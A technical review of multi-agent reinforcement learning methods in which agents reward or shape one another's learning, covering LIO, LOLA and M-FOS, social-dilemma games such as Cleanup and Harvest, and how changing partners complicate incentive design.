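# Learning to incentivise other agents, and the limits of opponent modelling when partners keep changing

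## Self-interested learners, social dilemmas and changing partners

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought a high reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Agents that all share a single reward only have to coordinate, but when each has its own reward, their interests can conflict. Agents that learn purely for themselves may then settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off. Game theorists call this a social dilemma.

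One remedy is to let agents give rewards to one another. The recipient learns from these rewards just as it learns from those the environment supplies. The best-known method of this kind is Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. LIO calculates how a reward will change the recipient's behaviour, which requires a model of each recipient. This requirement is reasonable when the same two or three agents train together for thousands of episodes, but less obviously so when partners keep changing.

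### Learning for oneself in a shared environment

The usual formal model is the Markov game. At each time step, each agent sees part of the environment's state, called its observation, and picks an action. The agents' actions together determine the next state, with some chance involved. Each agent then receives its own reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call this the extrinsic reward, to distinguish it from anything the agents add to it themselves. An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action for each observation.

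Agents also take later rewards into account, but give them less weight. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value with $\gamma = 0.99$, but almost none with $\gamma = 0.9$. Experiments on cooperation mostly use values near 1 because the benefits of cooperating tend to come late.

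Policy gradient methods are a common way to improve a policy. After an episode, the agent changes its policy's parameters $\theta$ (in practice, the weights of a neural network) like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and $\beta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The return $G_t$ is the discounted sum of the agent's rewards from time $t$ to the end of the episode. The update raises the probability of each action the agent chose in proportion to the return that followed. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, roughly the agent's expected return, from $G_t$, so that actions followed by lower returns than expected become less likely.

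That formula includes only the agent's own rewards and has no term for the other agents. They are part of the environment, and they complicate it because they are also learning, so it keeps changing. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent that ignores the others' learning a naive learner.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. In the version that much of this literature uses, the payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's payoff first:

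| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

An agent that defects gets 0 instead of −1 if the other agent cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Defecting gains 1 in either case, so a self-interested agent defects without needing to know anything about the other. Two such agents get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by both cooperating.

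A gradient learner also ends up defecting, without any reasoning. If an agent cooperates with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$, the agent's expected payoff per round is $-2 - p + 2q$. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and its partner's cooperation raises it by 2. The slope in $p$ is −1 whatever $q$ is, so every update lowers $p$ by the same amount until it reaches zero. Yang and colleagues derive this update in closed form, with payments included, and show that a payer can make the slope positive by giving the recipient over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting.

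That derivation covers agents with no memory. Once the game repeats and the agents can remember the last round, defection is no longer the only equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own). Another is for both agents to play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. This gives each agent −1 per round. Naive learners mostly failed to find it. Over 50 training runs with one round of memory, Foerster and colleagues measured an average of −1.98 per round, which means both agents defected almost all the time.

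That was the standard picture for some years, but *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) limits it. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners, each playing a long repeated game against all the others. The population ended in unconditional defection when every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, but it reached generous tit-for-tat when the rates were spread between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average. Generous tit-for-tat returns cooperation and, at these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness collapsed in both populations, but in the mixed one enough slow learners were still returning cooperation to make cooperating profitable again.

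Their analysis also gives a condition under which a selfish learner gains by cooperating more. Suppose cooperating lowers the learner's own payoff by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$. The learner gains if the partner's probability of cooperating is more than $c/b$ higher after the learner cooperates than after it defects. In the table above, $c = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the difference must exceed 50 percentage points.

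Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, found a different exception. A Q-learner estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Two such learners, with one round of memory and a constant rate of random exploration, never settle permanently on a strategy, so their behaviour is best measured by the share of time they spend on each one. For some payoffs and learning settings, they spend most of their time on cooperative strategies, notably one that cooperates after a round in which both players chose the same action and defects otherwise. Meylahn and Schäfer used the relative stability of the equilibria to derive a boundary that predicted fairly well where this happens, with classification scores between 0.85 and 0.95 out of 1.

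So the drift to defection holds exactly for memoryless agents and is typical of naive policy gradient learners, but selfish learning does not always lead to it. Both exceptions, though, rely on the same pairs meeting repeatedly, so a partner can later reward or punish what an agent does now. Economists call this prospect the shadow of the future, and neither study removes it.

### Four test games

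In a matrix game, an agent cooperates simply by choosing one of two actions. Researchers therefore also use games in which an agent must learn to carry out a sequence of actions before it can cooperate.

Escape Room, which Yang and colleagues designed, is the simplest of these games. Its $N$ agents can be at a start position, a lever or a door. The door opens only while $M$ of them pull the lever, and an agent that goes through it receives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Pulling the lever gives a reward of −1, as does every move made while too few agents are at the lever. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best possible total reward is 9, with 10 for the agent that leaves and −1 for the one at the lever. The environment doesn't reward the agent at the lever for cooperating, but the agent that leaves has a reason to. Independent policy gradient learners did not solve the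 game. They stayed where they were or went straight to the closed door.

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent cooperates by leaving the other's coins alone, which gives up a point each time and benefits one identifiable agent. If both take every coin they can, each can expect to score 0. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version with four agents. In that version, an agent can see only whether or not a coin is its own colour, so when it takes another agent's coin, it cannot tell which of the other three it has hurt.

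Hughes and colleagues described the rules of Cleanup and Harvest that later work adapted. In Cleanup, agents earn 1 for each apple they collect in a field. The apples depend on water from a separate aquifer, which fills with waste; as waste builds up, apples grow back more slowly, and above a certain level they stop. Each episode begins just past that level, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples, while everyone in the field profits. (Yang and colleagues later shrank the map and fixed the direction the agents face, so that an agent cannot stand among the apples and clean from there.)

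In Harvest, by contrast, agents cooperate by holding back. Apples are again worth 1 each, and they regrow faster where more uncollected apples remain nearby. If the agents take every apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the episode. An agent that leaves the last apples on a patch gives up immediate reward, and the benefit goes to whichever agents are there later, possibly including itself. It would be hard to say who should reward that agent for its restraint. The original experiments had five agents, while Altmann and colleagues use twelve, each of which sees only a seven-by-seven area of cells.

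Such rules do not make it obvious that a game is a dilemma, so Hughes and colleagues tested this by restricting what some agents could do. In Harvest they barred some agents from picking in sparse areas, which made them cooperators, and in Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean, which made them free-riders. They then trained the agents and compared the rewards of each type as the number of cooperators varied. In both games everyone did better if all cooperated than if all defected, but an individual could do better by defecting.

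### Who meets whom

An interaction graph shows which agents are partners at a given time, with each agent as a node and a link between any two that interact. In *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information*, Zhao, Zhou and Li (2026) build such graphs from time-stamped logs of who met whom in an office, a school and a village. They divide the logs into windows of a few hours or days and link two people within a window if they met at least once during it. Merging all the windows gives a single static graph that no longer shows when people met.

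Papers describe quite different situations as "dynamic" or "changing". There are four cases to distinguish, because the differences matter when incentivising a partner.

On a fixed graph, each agent has the same partners throughout. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, agents sit on a lattice and play only with their four immediate neighbours. Partners also stay the same in the experiments in which Yang and colleagues tested LIO, because one small group trains together from beginning to end.

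Random matching varies an agent's partner while keeping the graph fixed. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) places 32 agents on a graph and assigns each one a random neighbour as its opponent for every interaction. An agent with two neighbours will soon meet the same one again, while an agent with thirty may wait a long time. The paper leaves changing graphs to future work. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) takes random matching to its limit. In its game, a donor decides how much to give a recipient. One setting runs each ordered pair of agents exactly once per episode, so a donor never gets a second turn with the same recipient. This rules out ordinary reciprocity, where an agent repays the one that helped it.

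In some graphs, the links change while the population stays the same. Links can change because agents move. In the Harvest experiments of Altmann and colleagues, an agent's neighbours are whichever agents are in its field of view at that moment. Agents can also change their links deliberately. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) studies agents that cut links to unproductive partners and form new ones, so losing a partner may itself be a punishment. The effect on cooperation also depends on which links change. Zhao and colleagues keep the game partners fixed and vary only whose strategy an agent can observe and imitate, and they find that this helps cooperation. In earlier models, where the game partners also changed, frequent switching could suppress cooperation. These are models of imitation, not reinforcement learning, so they are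 at best a hint about learned payments.

The last case is an open population, which agents enter and leave. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, distinguish turnover, where agents join or leave for good, from absence, where an agent leaves and returns. Many learning methods assume a fixed set of agents, an assumption that turnover breaks and absence only weakens. Their experiment tests only absence, using simulated firefighters with a shared goal who drop out to recharge or repair their equipment and then come back. Their argument about turnover rests on analysis. *TANDEM* (2026) covers both with a general model in which only some members of a large population are active, and so able to act or observe, at each step.

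Links and attendance can change at the same time. Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2024), in *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations*, represent the two separately, with one random draw for the strength of each link and another for whether each agent takes part in the round. They prove that simple gradient learners still converge if the draws are independent from round to round, the learning steps shrink over time, and the game is of a well-behaved class with a single equilibrium. Convergence does not guarantee cooperation, because the learners converge to a Nash equilibrium of the average game, and in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

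Rewards were supposed to change that equilibrium, but they take time to work. Yang and colleagues point out that a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, which generally span several episodes. On a fixed graph, the giver is still there to benefit. Under random matching, another agent may meet the improved recipient first, and if the recipient has moved on or left the population, the reward may have benefited only strangers. Those strangers might be rewarding agents that the giver will meet later, or a reputation that follows agents to new partners might replace a shared history, but either would need to be shown. Can an agent learn whom to reward, and for what, if it may not meet the same partner again?

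## Learning what to pay by tracing its effect on the recipient's learning

Learning what rewards to give other agents is hard, even when the agents stay together. LIO was developed in response to problems with the obvious approach, which is to add a "give reward" action to an agent's existing actions and let ordinary reinforcement learning find out when to use it.

### The trouble with a "give reward" action

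In two-agent Escape Room, suppose the first agent can see the second agent's move and then send it a reward of 2, losing 2 itself. The second agent loses 1 by going to the lever, so the payment more than compensates it, and the first agent can leave through the door for a reward of 10. Both would gain, but only after payments over many episodes have changed the second agent's policy.

The payer's own policy gradient update misses a payment's effect on the recipient's learning. The update credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, but the recipient's policy does not change during that episode. The payer would therefore have got the same extrinsic reward without paying, and the payment appears in the update only as a loss of 2. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) had already described this difficulty for a central planner that pays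 other agents. The planner's payments affect its objective only by changing how the learners update their parameters, and standard methods do not account for that effect.

For games played once, there is even a proof that giving is a mistake. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, let each of $N$ agents choose a move and, at the same time, a gift $g_i$ that the other agents share equally. Gifts change agent $i$'s payoff by

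$$-g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

A gift only lowers the giver's own payoff, so giving nothing is better whatever the others do, and no agent gives anything at a pure-strategy equilibrium. Gifts can still help during training. In Stag Hunt, where hunting together gives the highest reward but hunting alone leaves the hunter worse off, early gifts made hunting less risky and made the agents more likely to settle on hunting together, after which the gifts stopped. The proof assumes that agents choose gifts and moves simultaneously, so that a gift cannot depend on what the recipient does. It therefore doesn't cover a payment for pulling the lever, which depends on the recipient's move.

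One early experiment looks more favourable to the simple approach. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) put ten Q-learners in Harvest and gave them a "gifting beam" that split a reward of 1 among the agents in range. Without gifts, the agents stripped the apples and earned little from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. When gifts came out of the giver's own reward, the group avoided this slump and reached its best return nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. Gifts from a separate budget made no difference.

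These agents probably hadn't learned to reward restraint, though. They could not tell one another apart. The group with costly gifts also started using a second beam much earlier, which removes a rival from the game for 25 steps, and every group eventually stopped overharvesting by reducing its numbers this way. So a "give reward" action can change how a group learns without any agent learning which behaviour to reward.

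### LOLA: looking ahead one learning step

To choose payments by their effect on the recipient's learning, an agent needs a way to calculate how the recipient will learn. Foerster and colleagues provided one in Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), where "opponent" means any other agent, including a potential partner. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with introducing opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on another agent's learning.

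Write $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ for agent 1's expected return when the two agents have policy parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. A naive learner changes $\theta^1$ to raise this value. A LOLA agent instead raises $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its return after agent 2 has taken one naive learning step, $\Delta\theta^2 = \beta \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. That step depends on $\theta^1$, because agent 2's rewards depend on what agent 1 does. Agent 1 can therefore choose a policy partly for the step it will induce. For small steps, the direction in which it moves is

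$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \beta \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{T} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The first term is naive learning. The second combines how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy shifts with how agent 1's policy alters the direction of agent 2's learning. A complete derivative would have another term, because agent 1's policy also affects how much agent 1 gains from a given shift. Foerster and colleagues dropped that term and left studying its effect to future work.

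In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners ended at −1.98 per round. Two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 over 50 runs and mostly played tit-for-tat. With gradients estimated from sampled games, they averaged −1.17. When a LOLA agent was paired with a naive learner, it got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent, which was shaping its partner's learning, gained more.

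All these agents could read each other's parameters. To remove that assumption, Foerster and colleagues used opponent modelling, which estimates another agent's policy from its observed behaviour. They used maximum likelihood to find the parameters $\hat\theta^2$ that make the other agent's observed actions most probable, and substituted these for the true ones. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60 percent of the time when they used fitted models. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so a fitted model cannot recover the real weights, and the error makes the gradients less accurate.

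LOLA has another weakness when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes the other will take a naive learning step. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself.

More importantly for payments, a LOLA agent can influence a partner only through its moves in the game, so it can reward cooperation only by cooperating. In Escape Room, the agent at the door has no move that compensates the other agent for what it loses by pulling the lever.

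Baumann and colleagues removed this restriction by placing a planner outside the game. It observed two learners playing a matrix game and chose rewards or penalties for them by differentiating through their next updates, as LOLA does. The learners came to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have defected. At first the planner rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it could hand out less by punishing the rare defections instead, and the amount it needed fell towards zero. But this planner maximised the players' total reward and received none from the game itself. In LIO, the players themselves make the same kind of calculation, and each rewards others only to increase its own return.

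### The algorithm

An LIO agent has two parts, and it trains them separately. One is an ordinary policy with parameters $\theta^i$. The other is the incentive function, with parameters $\eta^i$, which decides how much to pay each of the other agents. One iteration of training goes as follows, with $i$ as the payer and $j$ as a recipient. (In a group of LIO agents, every agent is both.)

The agents first play an episode. At each step, the payer's incentive function takes in the payer's own observation and the actions that all the others have just chosen, and puts out one number for each of them. In the experiments these numbers lie between 0 and a cap, which is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, so a payer can reward but not fine. The recipient's total reward is its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others pay it:

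$$r^j_t = r^{j,\text{env}}_t + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t)$$

The recipient then learns from this total with the usual policy gradient. The only change is that its return now includes payments, which depend on the payers' parameters. The recipient's updated policy parameters, $\hat\theta^j$, therefore depend on the payers' parameters too.

Next, the agents play a second episode with their new policies, and the payer uses it to judge its payments. It adjusts $\eta^i$ to raise

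$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \hat r^{i,\text{env}}_t\right] - \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \left\| r_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t) \right\|_1$$

The first part is the payer's extrinsic return in the second episode. It excludes payments from other agents because the payer's policy already learns from those. The second part is the total the payer paid out in the first episode, weighted by a cost coefficient $\alpha$.

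No payment appears in the first part, which is the same problem that defeated the "give reward" action. LIO solves it with the chain rule. Leaving the cost aside, and writing $J^i$ for the payer's extrinsic return, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\right)^{T} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$$

The first factor is how slightly different payments would have changed the recipient's newly learned policy. The payer gets it by differentiating the recipient's update. The second factor is how the payer's return changes when the recipient's policy changes. It resembles an ordinary policy gradient, except that it combines the recipient's action probabilities with the payer's return. The product of the two factors raises the payment for an action if the payer would benefit from the recipient taking it more often. Each recipient adds one term to the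 sum, so the computation grows in proportion to the size of the group.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) classes LIO as opponent shaping with reward transfers added, but Yang and colleagues point to further differences from LOLA. An LIO agent can influence others without changing its own behaviour, because its policy and its incentive function are separate. The term that LOLA drops has no counterpart in LIO, since a payer's incentive parameters affect every agent's reward except its own. LOLA predicts a partner's learning step before the partner takes it, whereas LIO waits until the recipient has learned from the payments and then measures the result on fresh data. To test whether waiting matters, Yang and colleagues built a variant that used the same episode for the recipient's learning and for the measurement. Its payer earned less, with more variation between runs,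 and paid more than it needed to.

### One update in the Prisoner's Dilemma

For agents without memory, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Let $q$ be the recipient's probability of cooperating, and let the payer give it $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting. Payments shift the recipient's usual slope of −1, so its update in a single round is

$$\hat q = q + \beta\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$$

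The payer gains 2 whenever the recipient switches from defecting to cooperating. Raising $\eta_C$ by one unit raises $\hat q$ by $\beta$, which raises the payer's payoff by $2\beta$. Raising $\eta_D$ by one unit lowers the payer's payoff by $2\beta$. Every update therefore raises the payment for cooperation and lowers the payment for defection.

Suppose the recipient cooperates with probability $q = 0.5$ and is paid $\eta_C = 1.0$ for cooperating and $\eta_D = 0.3$ for defecting, with learning rates of 0.1 for the recipient and 1 for the incentive function. Cooperating earns the recipient 0.3 less than defecting, so $q$ falls to 0.47. The payer then raises the payment for cooperation by $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, to 1.2, and lowers the payment for defection by the same amount, to 0.1. Cooperating now earns the recipient 0.1 more than defecting, so its next update raises $q$ to 0.48. The payer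 keeps adjusting the payments in the same direction, and $q$ keeps rising until the recipient always cooperates. The other agent's incentive function works the same way, which is how Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

The proof leaves out the cost of paying, and the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment also set $\alpha$ to 0. If payments counted in full, with $\alpha = 1$, a unit increase in $\eta_C$ would immediately cost the payer 0.5, since the recipient cooperates half the time. The benefit in the example is only 0.2, because the calculation covers a single learning step. The payer would therefore reduce the payment, even though a recipient that always cooperates is worth 2 per round to the payer and needs a payment of only a little more than 1.

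This is probably why Yang and colleagues found their method sensitive to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too high, rewards shrink to nothing before either agent has learned what they do. If it is zero, the agent giving them may do so to no purpose. They used $10^{-4}$ in Cleanup. In Escape Room they used 1, but applied the cost with a separate optimiser at a tenth of the incentive function's learning rate.

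Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* that LIO's incentive function generates the payment rather than taking it out of the payer's own reward. Unlike an ordinary transfer, a payment in LIO therefore adds reward to the game, which to some extent changes what kind of game it is.

### What happened in the experiments

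Yang and colleagues ran the Prisoner's Dilemma and Escape Room 20 times each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents could remember the last round, two LIO agents came close to −2, the joint reward for mutual cooperation. LOLA with sampled gradients did equally well, so the results from this game are no reason to prefer payments.

In Escape Room, LIO groups came close to the best possible total, which is 9 for two agents and 8 for three when two of them must pull the lever. They also reached the optimum with five agents when three had to pull it. Yang and colleagues let the comparison agents give rewards too, by adding "give reward" actions to policy gradient learners and to LOLA. Some versions gave a fixed amount and others could choose the amount. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

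The rewards were well targeted. Agents that ended up at the lever had received rewards for pulling it and almost nothing for other moves, while those that left through the door had received almost nothing for any move.

In an asymmetric version of the game, only one agent can leave and only the other, an ordinary policy gradient learner, can pull the lever. An LIO payer quickly brought the total reward close to 9, while LOLA with a "give reward" action did so in two of 20 runs. Yang and colleagues also tried a payer that kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, then learned from how well things had gone by the end. This payer also improved, but much more slowly. The result supports their diagnosis, because ordinary reinforcement learning did learn to pay once its horizon was long enough.

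In the main experiments, payers had access to the recipients' true parameters. A decentralised version fits a model of each recipient instead. After every episode, it finds the parameters that make the recipient's actions most probable, simulates the recipient's learning step on this model, and differentiates through the simulated step. It solved Escape Room with two and with three agents, but learned more slowly. That is encouraging after LOLA's losses in the Coin Game. However, Escape Room has only three positions, so a policy for it must be far easier to fit than one that works from images. The payer also needs to know what each recipient observes and the rewards it receives, which is harder to arrange when partners change.

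Cleanup is the most demanding test, but it used only two agents and five runs. On both a 7-by-7 and a 10-by-10 map, LIO agents collected more apples than ordinary learners, learners with "give reward" actions, and agents that lost reward for earning more than their partner. They came close to a pair that a central controller had trained to maximise the joint reward. One LIO agent cleaned the water while the other harvested apples and gave it rewards. The ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the same apples. However, LIO's incentive function received a direct signal of which agents had fired the cleaning beam, so it did not have to detect that action from the image.

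Yang and colleagues tested the harvester with three scripted partners during training to see what it had learned to reward. One partner cleaned successfully, one fired the beam but missed the waste, and one moved about in the river without firing. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the harvester gave significantly more reward for a hit than for a miss. After 40,000 episodes it was rewarding misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had stopped distinguishing misses from hits. This does little harm with the same partner. It might mislead a new partner that still had to learn to aim, but the experiment did not include one.

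### Exploitation on both sides of a payment

An LIO agent pays others to increase its own extrinsic return, and its objective gives no weight to the recipient's return. When Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary policy gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected and the other agent cooperated. Their joint reward was close to −3, which means that, before payments, the LIO agent got about 0 and the other agent about −3.

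Whether this is exploitation depends on the payments. If the recipient gets over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting, it still does better than the −2 of mutual defection. But it can lose out if it carries on after the payer cuts the payment. In the lopsided Escape Room, the recipient's total reward averaged below 0, although it could have had 0 by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that the early payments had biased its policy towards the lever and that its rate of exploration had then fallen. It rarely tried staying put, so it did not discover that pulling the lever was no longer worth it.

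Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure exploitation. An agent counts as exploited if its extrinsic reward plus incentives is less than it would have earned among ordinary learners, which cannot give incentives. The measure cannot detect exploitation in standard Escape Room, because ordinary learners go to the closed door and get −1, no better than an agent that pulls the lever without receiving incentives. Chelărescu therefore lowered the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1, which makes ordinary learners stay where they are and get 0. Of two LIO agents in this version, one took the whole reward for leaving, while the other kept going to the lever after it stopped receiving incentives and ended below 0.

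LIO recipients cannot refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some of them. Chelărescu gave recipients an action that rejects incoming rewards. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start. A game with more to share might have given a better result. In this one, pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1 and leaving brings a reward of 1.1, so both agents come out ahead only if the payment is between 1 and 1.1. Even so, refusal seems poorly suited to this problem, because the recipient is harmed when the payments stop, and by then it has nothing to refuse. It would have to foresee this and turn down the early, generous payments.

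In Cleanup, Chelărescu found that the paying agent was harmed instead. The harvester ended with −60 and the cleaner it paid with +100, whereas two ordinary learners got about 5 each. Chelărescu had kept LIO's default settings, which give the cost of paying almost no weight in training, but counted the payments in full in the results. A payer trained this way will probably overspend.

Agents can also abuse the payment channel deliberately. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) modified single members of LIO groups in Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten runs for each setting. One modified agent ignored the payments it received but kept paying others, and it consistently earned more than its partners. In Escape Room this also helped the group. Two agents found the best solution after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, perhaps because the modified agent could no longer be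 induced by payments to go to the lever, which left that role to the other agent.

Another modified agent sent everyone a reward of 50 whatever they did. LIO has no check on incoming rewards, so this one far outweighed all the others. Every action looked equally good to the recipients, so they stopped learning, and the group's success rate collapsed once exploration ended after about 1,800 episodes.

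In some later methods, agents agree on payments in advance. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents, depending on the state and their actions. The rule becomes binding only if every agent accepts it, and the transfers add no reward to the game. In one example, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5, which would be enough to deter defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where defecting gains 1. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also uses agreements to transfer reward, and looks for the smallest transfer that removes the dilemma. Contracts directly address the problem of a payer that stops paying, and they let the recipient refuse before it has changed its behaviour. But they need some means of enforcement, which LIO does not.

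Kong and colleagues let agents voluntarily give away a share of their own reward. Each partner's share depends on how helpful its last action was. To measure helpfulness, the agent estimates the value to itself of what everyone just did, then subtracts the value it would have expected given its prediction of that partner's behaviour. If the difference is negative, the partner gets nothing. In Cleanup with three scripted partners, the agent gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that only went after apples.

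This protects the payer against free-riders, but it does less for recipients. Under the formula, a partner earns nothing if the payer predicts its help with certainty, because the help never exceeds what the payer expected. Yet in a group of four such agents, the only one that cleaned got no apples but received the most gifts, so the predictions must have stayed uncertain enough for it to earn them. Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

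A recipient might also defend itself by retaliating. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), an agent called a Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much each partner has raised or lowered its expected return. It gives itself an extra reward equal to this balance multiplied by the effect of its current action on that partner's return. The Reciprocator is therefore rewarded for helping partners that have helped it and harming those that have harmed it. A partner that took the benefit and gave nothing back could expect the balance to become unfavourable. The formula also doesn't require the derivative of the partner's learning step, which both LOLA and LIO need.

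## Influencing other learners without a model of their parameters

An LIO payer calculates each payment by differentiating through the recipient's learning step, so it needs the recipient's policy parameters or a model fitted to its behaviour. Several later methods influence other learners without this calculation, which suggests that the need for partner models came from the mathematics of LOLA and LIO, not from incentives or opponent shaping as such. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) take this view furthest in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, arguing that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning if they train with a varied enough set of partners.

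Most of these methods shape partners through moves in the game, and only the central designers give rewards. Each method needs a substitute for the partner model, such as long access to the same partner, a record of its rewards, or many rounds of watching it play.

### Shaping by trial over many episodes

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat the whole course of a partner's learning as one long game. In their method, M-FOS, each step of this larger game is a complete episode of the ordinary one. Before each episode, the shaping agent chooses the policy it will play. Its partner learns from the episode by whatever rule it uses, and then the shaper chooses again. If $\phi^i_t$ and $\phi^{-i}_t$ are the shaper's and the partner's policies in episode $t$, and $R^i$ is the shaper's return, the shaper maximises

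$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R^i(\phi^i_t, \phi^{-i}_t)\right], \qquad \text{where } \phi^{-i}_{t+1} = f(\phi^i_t, \phi^{-i}_t)$$

The function $f$ is the partner's learning rule. A LOLA agent has to know this rule and differentiate it, while an M-FOS agent only observes its results. The M-FOS agent plays a sequence of episodes, after which the partner starts again with a random policy. Over many such sequences, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning which choices lead to a high total reward across a sequence.

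This avoids the problem that made the "give reward" action fail. Teaching a partner to cooperate lowers the shaper's reward in early episodes and raises it in later ones. A single run of the larger game now includes both, so the shaper can credit the later gains to the earlier teaching. The slow payer that Yang and colleagues tried in Escape Room learned to give rewards for the same reason.

M-FOS is model-free in that it does not use the partner's learning rule, rewards or any derivatives, but in the matrix games the shaper still reads the partner's current policy directly. Lu and colleagues hid the policy only in the Coin Game, where the shaper worked from recordings of the last episode. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which introduces a simplified version called Shaper, points out that the original M-FOS averages over a batch of these recordings at every update.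 This probably gives the shaper much more information about the partner than a single game would.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each match lasted 100 of the partner's updates. M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. LOLA's lead over such a learner was far smaller. The naive learner would have done better against M-FOS by always defecting, which never scores below −2 per round. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The partner could not find its best response in one gradient step, and by the next step M-FOS had changed policy again.

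M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm. They also trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update, and reported the better of the two results. With PPO, the two agents scored about −1.03 each, which is close to mutual cooperation.

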